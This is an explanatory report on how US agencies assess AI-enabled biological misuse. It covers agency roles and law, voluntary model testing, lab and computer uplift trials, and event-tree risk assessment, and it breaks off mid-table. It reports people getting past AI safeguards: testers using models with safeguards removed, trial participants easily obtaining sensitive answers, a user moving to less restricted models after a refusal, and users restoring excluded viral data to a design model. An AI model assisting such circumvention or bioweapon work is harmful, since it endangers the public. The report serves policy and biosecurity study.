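# How governments assess AI-enabled biological misuse across agencies, and the authority needed to act on the findings

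## Why no single agency can answer the question

AI-enabled biological misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence (AI) to help cause harm with a pathogen or toxin. To judge the danger, a government must know what AI models can do, which pathogens a person could realistically obtain and handle, who might want to do so, and how well vaccines, detectors and laws would hold up. In the United States, separate departments hold this knowledge, and often still others hold the powers to act on it. The first presidential order on the subject, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, already split the work. According to the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard study, the Defense Department was to study the security risks of AI in biology, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was to work out how to stress-test the screening of DNA orders, and the White House science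 office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were to draw up the screening standards. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the subject remained split among the departments.

### What an AI model could contribute

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. It can combine information from technical papers, explain a laboratory protocol and suggest why an experiment went wrong. Beginners have the most to gain from this kind of tutoring.

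A biological design tool learns from biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes. Other tools write new genetic sequences. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes an experiment from earlier that year in which scientists used AI models to design entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. A novice would struggle to do anything with such output. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes the views of experts at a 2025 roundtable, who said that chatbots may lower the barrier for people with little training, while design tools may expand what skilled people can attempt. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* gives priority to AI that would make it much easier to bring back extinct or laboratory-only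 viruses, or to create new variants that could start a pandemic.

The two kinds of model also reach the public by different routes, which matters for any agency monitoring them. A handful of companies run the leading chatbots and can change or withdraw them. Academic groups often make the code and trained models for their design tools free to download, and nobody can recall the copies. The Belfer Center estimates that about three percent of biological models have any safeguards. When Google DeepMind tried to restrict access to AlphaFold 3, scientists protested in an open letter, and within six months the company had released the code and the model.

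Uplift is how much better someone performs a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot's correct answer gives no uplift to a person who already owns the textbook it came from. Uplift also depends on the user's skill. The Belfer Center's definition covers both a trained researcher who picks up an advanced technique and a beginner who becomes competent. Trials that try to measure uplift have so far given mixed results.

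Turning a genetic sequence in a computer file into a weapon takes several more steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone must still make the DNA and test whether the design works, which it may not. An attacker would then have to grow the agent, produce enough of it and find a way to expose people to it. Most attempts by groups without state backing failed because of such difficulties, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried repeatedly to develop and use anthrax and botulinum toxin. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice at the bench and seldom write down. The barrier can be overcome, as the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 showed,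 and automated laboratories that run experiments with little human involvement could lower it further. But Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, which otherwise argues for concern, acknowledges that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

Scientists disagree about how large the risk is and how soon it will arrive. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that language models can already give meaningful technical guidance across the whole process of engineering a pathogen. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs whose argument appears in Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026), thinks such assessments often overrate AI and underrate both tacit knowledge and the difficulty of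 joining the stages of development into one working program. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* lists an analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, of transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial with novices. The chatbots frequently gave wrong advice, so a lack of hand skills was probably not the only thing that held the novices back. This supports the skeptics about the models of 2025, but better models could give better advice. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that impressive output may not translate into real capability, and that today's bottlenecks may not last.

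### What each US body holds

Suppose government testers find that a new chatbot gives correct advice on a laboratory step where novices usually fail. Working out what that finding means and how to respond would take people from different organizations. An intelligence analyst would have to assess whether any group is trying to take that step. A specialist in the pathogen would have to judge whether it is the hard part, and a secure laboratory might have to test the advice. Officials who buy vaccines would want to know whether the stockpile covers the agent, and a regulator would have to find a rule that applies to the chatbot, the DNA, or the laboratory.

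| Body | What it holds | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence on foreign programs and hostile groups | Laboratory work, purchasing money, regulatory power |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Pathogen expertise, laboratories, research grants, money for vaccines and drugs, some regulatory power | Foreign intelligence, tests of unreleased AI models |
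| Defense | Military intelligence, biodefense research, laboratories, purchasing money for the armed forces | Regulatory power over civilian laboratories and AI companies |
| Homeland Security | Detection programs, border enforcement | Much of the pathogen expertise, purchasing money for medicines |
| Energy | National laboratories with biologists and large computers | Regulatory power over biology, purchasing money for medicines |
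| Commerce | AI model testing, technical standards, export controls | Threat intelligence, high-containment laboratories, power to compel access to models |
| Agriculture | Expertise and laboratories for animal and plant disease, some regulatory power | Foreign intelligence, AI model testing |

HHS and the Defense Department come closest to having everything needed to answer the question, but neither could work through the chatbot example alone. HHS leads the federal medical response to biological threats and both funds and conducts research on pathogens. Yet the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that even in this field HHS does not always share key information from its reviews of risky experiments.

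Intelligence on foreign biological programs no longer has a dedicated office. The U.S. Code's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* section required the president to establish a center to lead all intelligence work on biosecurity and foreign biological threats. In August 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced that it would move the center's core functions into its Mission Integration unit and the National Intelligence Council. In December, Congress removed the requirement for a separate center and gave the task to the Director. The Director must therefore still integrate the intelligence, but the results of model tests or laboratory experiments come mostly from outside the intelligence agencies.

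The US government gets access to AI models mainly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST and tests the models. Developers grant this access voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026 set up a review in which developers may show the government their most advanced models up to thirty days before release, but the Belfer Center notes that the review is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity. A company could therefore complete the review without being asked about biology.

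An agency can also have the power to act but lack the expertise. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes border agents who can seize a suspicious biological sample but have no standard protocol for identifying it. These agents work for DHS, whose science directorate is itself rethinking how it detects biological agents, according to its officials in Graham's (2026) *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*.

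The number of agencies involved depends on how broadly one defines the question. GAO's *Federal Efforts to Develop Biological Threat Awareness* (2017) counted five that study biological threats: Homeland Security, Defense, Agriculture, HHS and the Environmental Protection Agency. By 2020, eight agencies sat on the government's Biodefense Steering Committee, according to GAO. The Institute for Progress' *Mapping America’s Biosurveillance*, which covers only the bodies that watch for outbreaks and attacks, adds the Postal Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service. AI companies and any agencies that regulate them were never part of these older groupings. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, asks who should regulate an AI that can design DNA. It could be treated as a munition under export control, a software product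 or a public health matter, and a different department would be responsible in each case.

### What existing law can enforce

Regulatory power is the scarcest item in the table. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that the United States has no single, overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity, and no enforceable penalties for breaking biosafety or biosecurity rules outside the Federal Select Agent Program. HHS and the Agriculture Department jointly run that program, which requires laboratories to register and follow its rules if they want to possess, use or transfer any of the dangerous agents and toxins on its list. Federal criminal law separately forbids making or keeping a biological agent as a weapon, but it does not require DNA suppliers or AI developers to check anything beforehand.

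A list of known agents is poorly suited to AI risks. The Belfer Center criticizes federal oversight for relying on lists that do not recognize novel threats, which could include a new sequence from a design tool. The program also regulates the possession of physical material, so its inspections do not cover a conversation with a chatbot or a design that exists only as data.

Outside the program, laboratory safety and security rest largely on agency guidelines, as GAO reported in February 2026, and on conditions that the government attaches to research funding. Two White House policies from 2026 set such conditions. The July policy, on high-risk research, covers work that would create or modify a dangerous agent from a computer design. It does not cover purely computational research, including the development of models that could produce such designs, unless a country or other entity of concern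 takes part. The November policy requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that screen their orders. The Congressional Research Service observes that the duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

No federal statute closes this gap for AI developers, whose binding duties come mainly from state law. California requires the largest developers to publish how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk of AI helping with biological weapons. Its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers unduly burdensome, and its proposal for a national standard contained no safeguards against biological risk.

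### The chain from evidence to action

Several groups have to work on a test result before it can change anything. Testers, laboratories and intelligence agencies first produce evidence. Someone then has to combine it into a risk assessment, which judges how likely a harm is and how large it would be, and states how uncertain those judgements are. The assessment has to be joint, because a model tester cannot judge an attacker's intentions and an intelligence analyst cannot judge a laboratory protocol.

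An assessment obliges nobody to act until an official turns it into a requirement, which is a stated need or duty that someone must meet, such as a rule, a purchase target or a research task. Most requirements cost money, and US agencies can spend only what Congress provides through appropriations, which permit them to spend money for stated purposes. Appropriations can fall far short of requirements. ASPR (2026), the HHS office that prepares for health emergencies, estimated that the agencies responsible for medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and the like) would fall $33.5 billion short of their projected needs over five years if funding stayed at the level proposed for fiscal year 2026. ASPR calculated those needs without regard to competing priorities, so Congress could reasonably decide to meet only some of them.

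Once a requirement and funding are in place, an agency can sign a contract, enforce a rule or start a research program. The evidence then needs to be reassessed, because it goes out of date quickly. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and had used models from 2022. A government that assesses the risk once and then spends several years buying or regulating may be acting on findings about models that are no longer in use.

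The chain crosses department lines at nearly every step, so someone has to take each finding from one department to the next. Coordination authority is the formal power of one office to direct, review or block what other agencies do on a shared problem. Convening power is much weaker. It lets an office call agencies to a meeting and ask for their help, but not compel it. Federal law requires the national biodefense strategy to describe each agency's roles and how agencies coordinate, but this description does not give anyone the right to overrule a department that neglects its role. The White House is the obvious place for that authority, though the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* cites press reports that at times after recent staff cuts, no official there worked solely on biosecurity.

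A government could also settle some of the handovers in advance. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, in addition to voluntary safeguards. A trigger would tie a particular finding to a particular response, so officials would not have to negotiate who acts first. It would work only if the agencies agreed on what counts as the finding, which depends on how well anyone can test an AI model for biological misuse.

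## Testing AI models for biological misuse

In the United States, the government tests an AI model for biological misuse only after the company that made it consents. The Belfer Center notes that the country has no comprehensive federal rules on reviewing models before release, auditing developers, reporting incidents or stopping a deployment.

### How a US government test comes about

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, gets that consent through voluntary agreements. It signed the first two in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated both and now has agreements with at least five developers.

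Under the agreements, developers often give testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A public chatbot refuses many dangerous questions, so testing it mostly shows how reliably it refuses. Testing the modified version gives a better idea of what a user could obtain by getting around the safeguards.

Writing good test questions for a model requires both biologists and intelligence analysts. Only people with security clearances can write or grade questions that draw on classified information about hostile groups. The Commerce Department gets this expertise from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce.

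CAISI chairs the taskforce, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (November 2024, updated May 2026). The founding members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency within HHS. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten, chose the leader of its generative AI program as one of its two representatives (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026 more than ten agencies were participating, though NIST does not name the new ones. The founding members did not include the Agriculture Department or ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, so officials who would have to act on a biological finding may not have been represented at the start.

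Evaluators from several of these agencies take part in CAISI's tests. NIST announced that these evaluators would develop new test methods, carry out joint risk assessments and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as adversaries. NIST did not say in the announcement which agency writes or marks the biological questions.

The public sees few of the test results. NIST's account of the taskforce contains no biological results. ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, an article on a financial website, reports that CAISI limits what it publishes for security reasons. The secrecy makes sense because a detailed report could show an attacker which model to use and what to ask, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking the work. Agencies that took part in a test presumably learn the result, but NIST describes no duty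 to send it to the officials who write DNA screening rules or buy vaccines.

CAISI's capacity is a further constraint. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House encouraged the center to evaluate models for biological risks. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned soon afterwards that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened the center and NIST.

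CSIS also wants CAISI to test biological design tools, including noncommercial ones, which CAISI's agreements with large companies do not cover. A single test before release would not be enough, because users can alter a tool after downloading it. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, excluded harmful viral data from its training set, but CSIS reports that users have already shown they can put such data back.

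### Plans for classified testing

In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that included a plan for classified evaluations of models' chemical and biological capabilities. Both NIST and PNNL trace the TRAINS taskforce to this memorandum. The taskforce continued after the change of administration and has since grown. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classified biological evaluations went ahead. NIST's updated page still cites the memorandum but mentions no completed evaluation, and the government might keep the results of one secret.

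President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also provides for classified testing, but only as part of its voluntary 30-day cybersecurity review. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, Trump gave agencies including NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop the framework for this review. They must also create a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify.

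David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". On that reading, the framework would not cover a model that advanced greatly in biology but not in hacking. Trump's order also bars agencies from using the framework to require government clearance before a model's release.

President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle look at a company's biological tests. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives no agency a right to see a model or a test result. Government testing for biological misuse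 still depends on CAISI's agreements.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Few tests of AI models involve a laboratory. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research group, found that benchmarks made up about 40 percent of the biological tests Anthropic described when releasing models, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Benchmark scores can be compared between companies and over time, but they cannot show whether a person could act on the answers. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, pointed out that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

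*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who marked the results did not know which group each participant was in.

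Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate.

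The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a participant had to succeed at all three tasks, so the chances multiply. Someone with an even chance at each of three unrelated tasks would complete all of them only one time in eight. With about 76 people in each group and about 6 percent succeeding, one or two lucky participants could substantially change the result.

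The chatbot group showed signs of a modest benefit in the smaller steps. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7 percent against 62.5 percent) and was statistically significant. The chatbot group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the internet group had completed the step.

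The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this method only after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. It still suggests that mid-2025 models were unlikely to have an enormous effect on novices.

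Real attackers would face harder conditions in some ways and easier ones in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks, could not study the subject at home and had received four hours of training in using chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although the researchers report that funders had no authority over the design.

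### Where the chatbots went wrong

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. This fits the view that people learn bench skills better by watching than by reading. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, also blamed the chatbots' advice. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, he recalls that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", and a novice would struggle to notice such errors.

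Researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chatbot group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out how much this mattered. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) focused on a planning step in one of the central tasks that needed no hand skills and where they expected chatbots to be especially useful.

Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 of the 77 people in the trial's chatbot group who went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The trial had originally counted 56 who asked for the right materials, but many of them had ordered several options and then used a wrong one. Twelve people finished the task, which is 41 percent of the 29 but only 21 percent of the 56. The lower rate had made a lack of skill at the bench look like the main obstacle.

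The true rate for the whole group could be lower, because people who got the plan right may also have been better at lab work. Nobody can know how the others would have done with good advice. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed, so bad planning was not the only obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but only another trial could show how many more people would succeed with better advice.

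### What novices achieved at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked on problems at a computer. The team, mainly from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, used eight sets of security-relevant biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using chatbots and using the internet alone. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds took on longer computing problems, usually one each, with or without chatbots. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. They were 4.16 times as accurate with chatbots as without them, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

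*Novice Uplift?*, a critique on Substack, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent. Novices with chatbots therefore still got most answers wrong. The critique also says the results were noisiest on the only task that, in its author's view, truly tested knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

Novices with chatbots beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. One of the three was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. According to Hindustan Times, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with chatbots 28 percent, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61 percent. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues or chatbots, so their scores may understate what they could do at work.

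Newer models explain part of the gap between the novices and the models working alone. But Zhang and colleagues also found in their own data that chatbots alone often outscored novices using chatbots. The participants were not getting the best out of the models, even though some had experience writing prompts, so a more skilled user could probably do better. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, as 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information.

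### Why the results seem to conflict

Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better technology cannot explain the difference between them.

| Measure | Internet only | With chatbots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial: completed the three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Laboratory trial: grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
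| Computer-based study: accuracy across all problem sets | about 5% | about 17% | 4.16 |

The ratios exaggerate the contrast between the two studies. Chatbots raised accuracy in the computer-based study by about 12 percentage points and success at growing cells by about 13. The first increase looks far larger as a multiple because novices' accuracy without chatbots was close to zero. An official who reads only that AI makes novices four times as accurate, or only that it made no significant difference, could misunderstand either study.

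The laboratory work also involved more than answering questions correctly at a computer. Participants had to work out what to ask, recognize bad answers, carry out good ones by hand, and repeat the process at each step. One mistake could undo all the earlier work. The chatbots could help with many of the steps and still leave the number of people who finished almost unchanged.

These results quickly become outdated. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial ended, and the researchers added both partway through. Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session. The analysis of the transcripts followed almost nine months later and showed that newer models already avoided some of the old errors. Repeating the experiment for every new model would be impractical. Even if Trump expanded the June order's 30-day review to cover biology, it would be too short for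 an eight-week trial.

Benchmarks can keep up with new models more easily than studies of people using those models can. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines a model's scores on several biological benchmarks into one number. SecureBio interprets the index's trend as a sign that models are becoming more useful for many of the tasks that biological misuse would require. But the index doesn't measure what a person would achieve with a model in a laboratory. Officials therefore have more recent evidence about models than about the people who use them.

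### What developers report about their own models

Developers also test their models against thresholds they set themselves. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. CSIS describes one of Anthropic's trials from that year, in which people used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic had decided that a score of 80 percent would indicate a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee scored 91 percent, but the average was below the threshold. The best score may matter more than the average when assessing misuse, since a single capable attacker could be enough.

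Anthropic now accepts that several of its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It now tests whether a model could help skilled teams create new ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's August 2026 risk report found its models may significantly help relevant threat actors but do not meet its threshold for novel weapons.

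Those two findings are compatible only because Anthropic rewrote the threshold. It used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" such actors, and it now applies to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new wording may be easier to test, because people can disagree about what counts as significant help. But under the old wording, the August finding might well have meant that the models had crossed the threshold. A government that relied on the company's thresholds could miss an increase in risk because the definition had changed.

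The evidence behind such judgements can also be limited. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, was unlikely to replace the specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. The company relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, who found the model weak in strategic judgement and original ideas. They may be right, but another group might disagree, and a company may not have time for this kind of review before a release.

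Outsiders can check only part of this testing. Anthropic redacted an appendix in the February 2026 version of its risk report. SecureBio, which reviewed one of Anthropic's recent risk reports, said an outside assessor would need all the unpublished data behind the company's judgement, and answers to follow-up questions, to reach public conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of the reports, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so. Anthropic gave outside groups an early version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other dangers, but it reported no such check for chemical and biological risks.

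### What developers see and pass on

Once a model is in use, its developer can also see what people try to do with it. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked accounts whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons. The company found about 35 distinct research efforts that concerned it in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. It described five cases in detail.

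*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes one case in which a user connected to a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible. Claude refused, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models through a disguised internet connection.

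The people in the five cases were working scientists, not novices, so the public trials offer little guidance on how much AI could have helped them.

Anthropic acknowledged it could not be certain whether any of these users intended harm. Vaccine developers often use the same methods as someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous. An intelligence agency might know whether an institute has links to a weapons program, and a government virologist could judge whether the work made sense as vaccine research. But Anthropic has the users' conversations, and it noted in its report that developers can see threats in real-world use that governments cannot.

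The company voluntarily shared its findings with government authorities, AI safety organizations and industry partners, as there is no comprehensive federal rule on reporting such incidents. Another developer might look for different warning signs or not share its findings. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable called for sustained channels for government and industry to share technical information.

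Such channels would have to carry information in both directions. If CAISI learned how users had tried to get around a model's safeguards, it could include those methods in its next test. If it found a new weakness, it could tell the developer what to look for in the company's records. Leong does not say which authorities received Anthropic's findings, so it is unclear whether the findings reached the people who test the models.

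## Combining the evidence into one risk assessment

Before officials can decide what to buy or regulate, someone has to put model tests, intelligence reports and developers' records on a common scale. When DHS first assessed bioterrorism risk in 2006, it combined the evidence then available in an event tree.

### How an event tree works

An event tree divides an attack into steps, such as choosing a pathogen and acquiring it. Each route through the tree is a scenario. For every scenario, analysts estimate how often someone attempts it, how likely the attempt is to succeed at each step, and how much harm a completed attack would do. They multiply these figures together and then add up the results for all the scenarios:

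H = Σ (f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × C)

H is the expected harm per year, and f is the number of attempts per year. Each p is the probability that someone who has completed the earlier steps completes the next one, and C is the harm from a completed attack. Σ sums the expression in brackets over all scenarios.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agencies each hold part of the evidence about a three-step attack that someone attempts once every ten years. The chances of success at the three steps are 20, 10 and 50 percent, so one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A successful attack kills 10,000 people. Expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. This is a long-run average, since such an attack would succeed only about once in a thousand years.

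One agency then finds that AI doubles the chance of success at the first step. A second agency, which has studied only the second step, finds the same increase there. Each reports that AI has doubled the risk.

| Invented example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three steps | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 10% | 50% | 1% | 10 |
| First agency's finding | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2% | 20 |
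| Second agency's finding | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2% | 20 |
| Both findings | 40% | 20% | 50% | 4% | 40 |

Each agency is right about its own step, but the combined rise is fourfold. An official who added the two increases would estimate 30 deaths a year, and one who took the second report as confirmation of the first would estimate only 20.

The fourfold figure holds only if the second doubling applies to everyone who gets through the first step with AI's help. Some people who pass that step only because of AI may be less skilled than those who would have managed alone. If they had only a 10 percent chance at the second step, the average chance at that step would be 15 percent, and expected harm would be 30 deaths a year. The laboratory trial with novices tested the tasks separately, so it cannot show how such gains combine.

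Uncertainty about the number of attempts can outweigh all of this. Suppose intelligence analysts can say only that people attempt the attack between once a century and once a year. Expected harm is then between 1 and 100 deaths a year without AI and between 4 and 400 with both doublings, so a figure of 50 would fit either case.

The ratio between the two cases is still four, because the number of attempts is the same in both and cancels out. Test results may therefore show that AI is making the danger worse without showing whether the government should spend ten million dollars on it or ten billion. The ratio also holds only if AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If chatbots led ten times as many people to try, with the same chances of success, the increase would be fortyfold, and tests of a model's abilities would not reveal the extra attempts.

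### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

A 2002 White House homeland security strategy and a 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess the biological weapons threat in coordination with other departments. The directive called for a new assessment every two years to guide the government's biodefense spending. According to the National Academies, DHS completed its first assessment in January 2006 and issued the report that October.

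*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how the assessment worked. A contractor, Battelle, covered 27 natural pathogens and one engineered agent, a form of anthrax resistant to several drugs. Dozens of biological weapons experts estimated the probabilities in the event tree. Computer models estimated the consequences, sometimes by simulating how a disease would spread through a population. DHS then ranked the 28 agents by risk.

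DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. Parnell chaired the review committee, and his co-authors were members. They concluded unanimously that DHS should not base later assessments on this one.

Their main objection was that the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as an engineer would to earthquakes or reactor failures, even though terrorists look for weak targets and adapt. Parnell and colleagues argue that the method would have produced an insignificant risk estimate for the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the probabilities of choosing those targets and that weapon would have been small.

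That analogy is weaker than the objection behind it. A small result for one scenario is not a mistake if the tree adds it to the results for many others. The more serious problem arises when the government uses the tree to choose a defense. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers choose one agent 60 percent of the time and an equally harmful one 40 percent of the time, and that the government buys a perfect vaccine against the first. A tree with fixed probabilities would show expected harm falling by 60 percent. If the attackers switch to the second agent, expected harm does not fall at all.

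The committee proposed three alternatives that calculate the attacker's best choice instead of asking experts to guess it. The first represents the choices of both sides as decisions. The second follows a sequence in which the government invests in defenses, the attacker sees them and responds, and the government then reacts with the defenses it has bought. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does.

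Parnell and colleagues also criticize the assessment's false precision. The disease models needed more detailed data than anyone had for any agent on the list, including anthrax, so the modelers filled the gaps with broad assumptions. Officials outside the project could not easily change those assumptions or compare different defenses. The committee's full report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2008), adds that mathematical and statistical mistakes corrupted some of the results.

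### The department's response

DHS (2008) reviewed the committee's draft and rejected its verdict. It acknowledged one mathematical mistake but said this had not affected the results. An interim report from the committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and DHS could not see what justified the change. A simpler analysis that DHS had run alongside the event tree also confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities.

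DHS answered the main objection by saying that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide. It also criticized the proposed alternatives for assuming that an attacker knows which choices will cause the most harm. Even the US government, after years of sophisticated modeling, could not always predict that. A realistic model would need data on what the attacker believes will happen, and DHS said that no such data existed.

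Each side had a good point. An analyst can allow for an attacker's current aims when choosing a probability, but a single fixed number cannot show how the attacker would respond to a new vaccine. A model of a perfectly informed attacker shows a response, but possibly one that no real group would work out. AI makes the dispute harder to settle. A capable chatbot might help attackers compare options, which would weaken the department's argument that terrorists lack good information, but it could also mislead them.

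DHS also complained that more than a third of the committee's 13 recommendations concerned the scope of the assessment, which the White House had set and the department's scientists could not readily change. In its public reply to the final report, DHS promised to adopt all recommendations that were "credible, substantiated and actionable", leaving itself to decide which ones qualified.

### How officials used the results

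By 2012, DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) examined how the department had used them.

| What GAO examined | Used the assessments directly | Used them indirectly or in part, according to DHS | Did not use them |
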